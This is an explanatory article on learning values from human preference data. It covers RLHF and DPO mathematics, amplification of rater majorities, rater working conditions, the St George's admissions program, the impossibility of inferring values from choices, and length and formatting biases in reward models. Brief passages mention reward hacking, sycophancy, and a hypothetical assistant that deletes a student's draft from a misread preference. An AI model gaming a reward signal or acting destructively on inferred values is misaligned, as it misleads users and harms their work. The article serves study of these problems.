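# Learning values from human choices, and the biases and tastes that come with them

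## How a model is trained on human comparisons, and where the rater comes in

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A model at that stage can give many answers to a question, good and bad, but its training hasn't taught it which ones people would want. Developers use human choices to teach it much of this. People pick the best of two or more answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they picked. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare or score the answers are called raters, each recorded choice between two answers is a comparison, and the collected choices are preference data.

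In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives an example of a simple comparison, in which a rater sees two answers about the capital of France. One is the single word "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater picks the longer answer, and the training data records that choice but not the reason for it.

The rater may have chosen the longer answer after thinking about what the person asking would need and deciding that some context would help. That is a considered value, which the rater could offer to others as a reason. Perhaps the rater just enjoys a fuller sentence and wouldn't expect everyone to agree, which makes it a taste. The longer answer may also have looked more careful than it was because it gave an exact year, which the rater never checked. That is a bias, because a rater who noticed it would probably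 want to take the choice back. Some choices are slips, made because the rater was in a hurry or hit the wrong button.

A judgement pattern is any regularity in what a rater chooses. A taste is a judgement pattern that the rater would stand by but that others may not share. A bias is one that the rater would reject on reflection, or that the people who set the task did not mean to reward. Slips follow no pattern, so they add noise to the data without shifting it in any particular direction, while a taste or bias that many raters share shifts it the same way across thousands of comparisons.

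The line between taste and bias is disputed, partly because the two tests for bias can disagree. A rater who likes emojis in a friendly message, and would defend them, has a taste. If the company that pays for the ratings wants fewer emojis, the same liking is a bias in that company's data. Stanford's *Chapter 6*, a set of slides from a course on machine learning from human preferences, makes the case that such classifications are themselves value choices. The running example there is an AI assistant that learns from scientists' reviews of each other's papers. An overloaded reviewer grows less tolerant of marginal papers, and the usual statistical model, which assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on context, in effect treats that shift as irrational and ignores it. But the overloaded reviewers are often the junior ones, so the model fits them worst. Harsh reviewers pose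 a similar problem. An assistant could help them to be consistently harsh, or it could nudge them towards the community's standards, and those standards may be no more than the habits of the dominant group. (Whether a recorded choice expresses any preference at all is a further question.)

### From comparisons to a trained model

The procedure has changed little for years. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes essentially the same stages as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good answers. The result is the base model, meaning the model before it is trained on preference data. Technical papers often call it the reference model.

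Next, the base model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater says which is better. Developers ask for a comparison because judging is much easier than writing. Most people can choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, another of Lambert's examples, even if they couldn't write a good one. A program also couldn't check the answer, because there is no correct poem to compare it with.

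Many interfaces let raters record how strong their preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work on Claude, has no tie option, so the rater has to favor one answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that developers still reduce the result to a win or loss before training. A strong preference then counts the same as a slight one. The winning answer may also be incorrect, since the rater only had to prefer it to the other one.

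The next stage turns the choices into numbers. A reward model is a second neural network, often a copy of the base model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to give each answer a score that predicts which answers raters would choose. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

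Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. The score of answer y to prompt x is r(x, y), and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if y₁ scores one point higher and 88% if y₁ scores two points higher. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt therefore changes none of the predictions, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the final trained model either.

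To fit the scores, developers minimise a penalty over all the comparisons. For one comparison the penalty is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. If the chosen answer is already one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31. If it is one point behind, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the order the rater gave. Whatever lies behind the choices ends up in the same number. Lambert's lecture lists honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a single score compresses, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater happened to use.

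Developers then train the language model itself to produce answers with high scores, while holding it near the base model. The quantity they maximise is

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the answers the model gives. In the second, π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model gives more of the answers that the base model seldom gives. The number β is the optimisation strength. A large β makes the penalty for moving away from the base model small, so training pushes harder towards high scores.

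Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those the raters compared, and without the penalty the language model would end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second point with raters who split 51% to 49% between two answers. A model that maximises the score alone will always give the answer that the 51% preferred.

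The maximisation has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Each answer starts with its probability in the base model. Training multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the results add up to one. Papers define β differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 primer, calls β the "tilt strength" and uses it as in the formula above, whereas Rafailov and colleagues write β for its inverse. Their default setting of 0.1 is therefore β = 10 in this formula, and the 0.5 they used for summarising forum posts is β = 2.

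The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation. In practice, developers approach that result with a reinforcement learning algorithm, though training can stop before reaching it. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses RLHF alongside another method, which leaves the model unchanged, generates N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

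Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the solution above so that the score stands on the left:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. The penalty for one comparison becomes

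−log σ( (1/β) × log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − (1/β) × log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Every quantity in the DPO formula comes from the language model or the base model, so developers can train on the comparisons directly. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting can reduce a model to repeating one word. In experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue, though Xiao and colleagues cite later studies that found it weaker. In theory, the choice of method makes little difference to the rater's influence, because both methods aim at the same solution and both pass patterns in the rater's judgements on to the model.

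### What optimisation does to a 60% preference

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that are equally good, but one is longer, and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits this exactly must score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Training then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.405 × β), which is 1.5 to the power β. If the base model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives the longer one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 10. The last column repeats the calculation for a base model that gives the longer answer 20% of the time.

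| Optimisation strength β | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Share of longer answers, base model at 50% | Share of longer answers, base model at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 36% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% | 94% |

The raters behaved identically in every row. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the general result for two answers, for both RLHF and DPO, and concludes that training "vastly overrepresents the majority preference" when people disagree. The outcome also depends on the base model. One that gives the longer answer once in ten thousand times would still give it less than 1% of the time after training at β = 10. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows more generally that the shift depends on how undecided the base model was before training.

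Amplification is often what developers want. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it half the time. If 60% of raters recognised a correct answer and the others slipped, a model that gave the correct answer 98% of the time would be a clear improvement on its raters. The same result is much harder to defend for a taste. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the prompt asks for a drink and the two answers are coffee and tea. A 60% majority for coffee is no reason to recommend it to nearly everyone. If the 60% came from a bias, training has turned a mild error into one the model makes almost every time. The formula gives the same result in all three cases because the score gap is 0.405 in each.

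The gap also doesn't show how the raters divided. A 60% share could mean that every rater slightly prefers longer answers, or that six raters in ten always prefer them and the other four never do. Both groups would produce the same score and the same trained model. Disagreement on this scale is common. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early projects, even with trained raters.

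They also propose replacing the penalty for moving away from the base model with a term that rewards variety, because the trained model otherwise reproduces the raters' split only when β = 1 and the base model favours neither answer. In their tests on two small models, this brought the output 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, by their measure of distance. The change does not correct a bias in the comparisons, which the model would reproduce at its original strength.

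### Who makes the choices in 2026

Preference data for current models comes from users, paid specialists and AI judges, which are models that make the comparisons in place of a human rater. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and image generators such as Midjourney learn from which of several pictures a user selects. Lambert notes that some companies train on these clicks and others use them only to evaluate models. Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and $150 for poets. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI choices is unknown for the latest models.

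*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, gives an unusually close view of paid raters at work on an OpenAI project. It draws on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors read people's conversations with ChatGPT and judge its replies. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, but not the username. Some tasks include a "user memories summary" outlining what that person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they live. OpenAI first runs the conversations through an automatic filter for personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

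The rater reads the prompt, writes a summary of what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques ChatGPT's replies. According to *Avslöjandet*, a Swedish article on the investigation by Dagens PS, each task has four replies, and the rater scores each one from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hard to improve in any meaningful way). If all four scores differ, a developer can turn them into six comparisons.

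The preferred style in one guide is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists faults that raters look for, including stock AI phrasing, a patronising tone, too many emojis, flattery, and claims to personal experience such as "as a chef". Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. These instructions override some personal tastes, so a rater who enjoys emojis still has to mark down their overuse. Raters must still judge how much warmth is appropriate for a stranger whose purpose they have had to guess.

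Guidelines can also cover only the patterns that someone thought to write down. Lambert describes a tendency to let the opening words of an answer decide the choice, a bias few raters would know they had. In International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, one contractor reports that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. Scores from different weeks may therefore reflect different standards, even when they come from the same person.

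Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use human review to improve their models, and Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, found contractors reviewing the prompts and images that people give to Microsoft's Copilot. Working conditions across the industry make mistakes easy. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor on a project for a leading AI laboratory where the client sharply cut the time for each task, and work that ran over went unpaid. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for having AI do their work, which the rules forbid and reviewers try to detect from signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

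Careless choices weaken a shared judgement pattern less than one might expect. Suppose the raters who choose the longer answer 60% of the time instead toss a coin on one comparison in five. They then choose the longer answer 58% of the time, and the score gap falls from 0.405 to 0.323. At β = 10, with a base model that gives the longer answer half the time, the trained model still gives it 96% of the time. If saboteurs reversed the raters' choices on that fifth of comparisons instead, the raters' share would be 56%, and the trained model would give the longer answer 92% of the time.

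## A medical school's admissions program, and why choices alone cannot separate values from bias

Decades before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings, St George's Hospital Medical School in London built a computer program from its staff's past admissions choices. The school received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. It interviewed a quarter of the applicants and made offers to roughly 70% of those, so most people's chances depended on how the selectors read a written form. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, studied how he and his colleagues chose, then wrote a program to "mimic" them. He wanted to save time, and he hoped that applying the same rules to everyone would remove inconsistencies between selectors.

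In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the selection panel. Its gradings matched the panel's 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. The form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average.

Some staff noticed, and an internal review found the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from past admissions data and would make little difference. Then in November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, walked past an office where an administrator was running the program. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, which turned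 an interview into a rejection because lower scores were better. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission reported on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted its findings, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, *St George's medical school*). *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988) that the AI Incident Database reproduces, says the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination that may have denied as many as 60 applicants a year an interview. The editorial also says that the commission decided against serving a formal notice on the school, and that the school offered places to three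 people it had rejected.

The school's intake had given no sign of a problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that many of the non-white students had got the grades and entered through clearing, the late round when universities fill their remaining places. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-white entrants and 11% of white ones. St George's scrapped the program after the report.

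The program did succeed in copying the selectors, though. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. A fairer program would have matched the selectors' decisions less closely. If the number of interviews was fixed, interviewing 60 more applicants would have meant rejecting 60 others. Up to 120 decisions in 2,000, or 6%, would then have departed from the panel's standards, and each would have counted as a mistake in a test of agreement with the panel.

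A high rate of agreement also doesn't explain why the selectors chose as they did, and people who knew the case gave different reasons. Collier blames racism and sexism among the staff. Lowry and Macpherson suggest that selectors in medicine may worry about women taking time off for their families, or treat a foreign name as a sign of poor English, although they note that anyone applying on the St George's form would have had good English. They add that discrimination often has no explanation beyond tradition. The penalties expressed a value, however objectionable, if the selectors wanted fewer women and fewer foreign names, but were a bias if the selectors wanted the best future doctors and misjudged who those would be.

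### One set of choices, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices cannot settle such a question, however many of them there are. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person values it. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The resulting behaviour is the policy, π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

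p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's policy, π, and wants to know their reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so further watching adds nothing. Every reward function still fits, because one can define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

Some of the explanations that fit are direct opposites. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A rational planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, turns R_π into π. Now reverse the sign, so that the person's actual choices score −1 and the alternatives 0, and use a perverse planner that always picks the lowest reward. The behaviour is the same. It is the same again if the person values nothing and a planner that ignores reward produces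 π by rote. Writing p_g for the rational planner, −p_g for the perverse one and p_π for the one that works by rote,

p_g(R_π) = (−p_g)(−R_π) = p_π(0) = π

The sign reversal works on realistic explanations too. If a planner p produces π from a reward R, then a planner that flips the sign of its input and then applies p will produce π from −R.

The selectors' records at St George's fit all of the following accounts equally well.

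| What the selectors want | How they choose | What a program serving them should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades, fewer women and fewer foreign names | Competently | Keep the penalties |
| The best future doctors | They mistake sex and name for signs of a worse doctor | Drop the penalties |
| The reverse of everything they choose | They get it wrong every time | Turn the ranking upside down |
| Nothing in particular | By custom | Anything, since they don't mind |

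Nobody would believe the third row, but it is consistent with the records. Choosing the wrong row can also lead to very bad outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half of the worst possible.

Testing the selectors would not, by itself, have shown why they penalized foreign applicants. If the school had given them proof that an applicant spoke excellent English, they might have dropped the penalty. Concluding that they had been worried about English would mean assuming that people who act on a mistaken belief give it up when they see evidence. A selector who disliked foreigners might also have dropped the penalty, out of embarrassment, once the excuse was gone. The policy π already includes the selectors' responses to every test of this kind,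 so the theorem still holds.

Looking at a person's internal reasoning might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. An observer could tell which explanation was right by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the observer knew what each part of her brain represented. Reading the code at St George's did not give this kind of access. By Franglen's account, the rules came from past admissions data, so they could show what the selectors had penalised but not why.

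### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle might seem to rule out a selector who wants bad doctors and reliably fails to get them, because that explanation sounds contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward recovers π. This takes one short instruction, so no such explanation can be much shorter than π itself. The artificial explanations are barely longer than π, because "give 1 to whatever π does" and "pick the highest" are also short instructions, so they are among the simplest available. Turning an explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so preferring simpler explanations cannot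 separate a person's values from their exact reverse.

The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. One could design a language that expressed the true explanation in a single character, but one would have to know that explanation already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't avoid the problem.

They argue that a believable account of a person would be longer than the artificial ones because it would have to give the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much those participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This part of the case is a conjecture supported by examples, and the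 result about opposite values does not depend on it.

To get any further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot get this belief from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows purely from statements about what is. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, which suggests that they share many such assumptions without noticing.

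Training on preference data also relies on an assumption, since the Bradley–Terry formula treats inconsistency as noise and every regular pattern as part of the score. If it had been fitted to the panel's decisions, it would have given applicants with foreign names a lower score and treated the difference as something the selectors valued. Checking the selectors' consistency would not have revealed this bias, because they applied the penalty consistently enough for a program to learn it. Collier's test revealed it because he changed only the applicant's sex and race and assumed that neither should count. That assumption came from the law and his own convictions, and he could not have found it in the admissions records.

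### Building in the errors people make

One approach is to describe human errors explicitly so that the observer can account for them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that assumed these choices reflected the smoker's values could accurately predict the next cigarette and still be wrong about those values.

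Their simulated people can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away feels worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the person's impatience. At k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. When both rewards are 30 days further away, the person prefers the $110, because $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23. Some of these people fail to foresee that they will change their minds. One sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Others foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop.

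The observer starts with a wide range of possible preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience, then uses Bayes' rule to favour the combinations that best predict the person's actions. In one test, a person ends up at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without impatience infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The fuller model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three walks, 54% also chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this as support for their model, though the margin of error is seven points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Their more convincing evidence comes from 71 people who explained one of two walks in their own words. Most wrote about false beliefs, preferences or temptation, all of which the model can represent.

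This method assumes that the person's errors are all of the kinds on the list. It also treats the undiscounted value as what the person really wants, so it counts giving in to the donut as a bias. If someone would happily defend eating the donut, the model would wrongly classify a taste as a bias.

For St George's, the list would need to include a false belief about applicants' English. Suppose the 15-point penalty is the sum of a dislike worth t points and a mistaken belief worth b points, so that t + b = 15. An observer can learn only the total from the selectors' choices. One who expects selectors to mean well will attribute most of the penalty to the mistaken belief, while a more cynical observer will attribute it to dislike.

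*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) goes further by restricting what a person can want. The person makes yes-or-no decisions without being sure of the facts, and the only preference to learn is how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. If admitting a weak student is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, an ideal selector admits only applicants who are at least 75% likely to be good. Borderline cases show where that threshold lies, and the paper finds that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. Under certain conditions, this works even for people who decide imperfectly. But a selector who wants fewer women has a preference that isn't about mistakes, and this framework could only represent it as an error or as an unusually strict threshold for women.

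A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can reach for one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer can infer this preference only if they already know the person is an optimist.

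### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so researchers have also tried to learn the planner from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did. The impossibility theorem applies here too, so they added assumptions. In both versions of the method, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one, they also relied on knowing what the person wanted in some tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to rational and first trained the network to imitate a rational planner.

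They tested both on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around small grids with rewards and hazards. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time. Each kind came with and without random noise in its actions. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred values.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect rationality | Assume rationality with noise | Learn the planner, some rewards known | Learn the planner, near-rational start | Learn the planner, no such start |
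|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 2.6% |
| Rational with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 2.6% |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 2.6% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the rewards together without the near-rational start. The inferred values were almost useless, yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the rational person's actions, against 64% with the near-rational start. Like the program at St George's, it copied choices well but gave almost no guidance about what the person wanted.

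To use known rewards, St George's would have needed applications for which everyone already agreed on the right scores, such as identical forms with different names. A program could have learned from those how much the panel marked down a foreign name, and corrected for it in other applications. But somebody would first have had to decide that identical forms deserve identical scores, which was the question in dispute. Assuming that the selectors were close to rational could have made the problem worse, because a penalty they applied year after year would then look like something they wanted.

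Learning the planner also had a practical drawback. For a rational person, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the available reward, while the neural network recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks of the time. They tested only simulated people, whose values they had set themselves.

### When the assumed error is the wrong one

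The table also shows that a small mistake about how a person chooses can have a large effect. A model that assumes perfect rationality recovers 87.3% of the reward from a rational person, but only 8.5% if the same person sometimes acts at random. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student made the common error of underestimating the work. An assistant that assumed impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

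Several theoretical papers examine how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly how far a person can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred values go wrong. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar worst case but gives reasons to expect better in ordinary cases. If the person's behaviour meets a mathematical condition called log-concavity, the error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, better models of people consistently led to better estimates of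 what they valued.

So improving the model is worthwhile, but it guarantees nothing unless we also assume that people meet the condition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. A developer can't easily check how large the remaining error is, because a model can predict choices well and still estimate values very badly.

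*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach, which assumes that a person starts out making mistakes and gets better at pursuing a fixed goal. The paper proves that some methods can recover the goal under particular versions of this assumption, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. By this reasoning, a selection panel whose penalty for foreign names shrank every year might be unlearning a mistake, while a penalty that never changed would look intentional. After 1982 the selectors at St George's no longer did the initial screening, so they made no new screening choices that could show such a change.

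## Longer answers, lists and bold type

Answer length is easier to study than a penalty for foreign names, because a program can count words and anyone can write a longer or shorter version of an answer to see what changes. Singhal, Xu and colleagues did much of the early work in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They found that the longer of two answers won 56%, 60% and 63% of the time in three public preference datasets.

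Only the 56% comes from raters comparing answers, in WebGPT, a collection of long answers to general questions. The 60% comes from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The 63% comes from RLCD, a dataset in which nobody chose the winners. A language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one of them worse, and the other counts as the winner. In some collections, chosen answers are hardly longer than rejected ones. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

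### How a slight preference for length grows

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and then used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model with RLHF. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose in exact step with length.

| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Correlation of score with length | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of the score gain not due to length |
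|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 to 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 to 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from comparing scores before and after RLHF among answers of similar length, grouped into 20-token ranges. On WebGPT, scores within these groups hardly improved, so nearly all of the measured improvement came from longer answers. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length, which may be why other features contributed more there.

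Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented padding by repetition, so the model had to add description instead.

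The preference for longer answers is weakest in the WebGPT data, yet the reward model trained on that data followed length most closely. It predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly, so it had learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons during training and found that the reward models stayed unsure about most of them. The models' confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model that can't work out why raters chose as they did can still reduce its errors by relying on length.

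Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked well on Stack Exchange. The correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained model's answers became shorter than the starting model's and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Developers have since curated their data to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. For each problem they produced a correct answer and a wrong one, both under 200 words on average, and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An older reward model did no better than chance between the two short answers, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer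 models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that reward models that grade each step of a model's reasoning also give longer steps higher scores, even when the logic is the same.

### Lists, bold type, links and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to formatting. In a collection of votes by chatbot users, 7.6% of chosen answers contained bold type, against 4.5% of rejected ones. For lists, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate collection judged by GPT-4, the difference for bold type was much larger, at 43% against 17%. Better answers may use more formatting, so these figures don't show that users or GPT-4 chose answers because of it.

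To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a given format and removed only the format. They made 200 pairs of original and altered answers for each format and gave them to seven AI judges and reward models. An unbiased judge or model would favour the formatted answer 50% of the time, with ties counted as half.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
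|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97% | 94% | 71% | 85% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| Zephyr | 38% | 50% | 27% | 58% |

GPT-4 Turbo, Skywork-Critic and Pairwise-model-Llama-3 favoured every format. ArmoRM, which scores qualities such as helpfulness separately before combining them, was close to neutral on lists and emojis but not on bold type. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for lists was 84%, up from 69% in FsfairX.

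These percentages show how often one answer scored higher than the other, but not by how much. Suppose raters choose bold answers 56% of the time and a reward model learns this perfectly. If two answers differ only in bold type, the model will score the bold one slightly higher every time, and the table will show 100%. A high percentage can therefore reflect a weak preference, though training a language model on these scores can turn even a small, consistent gap into a strong tendency.

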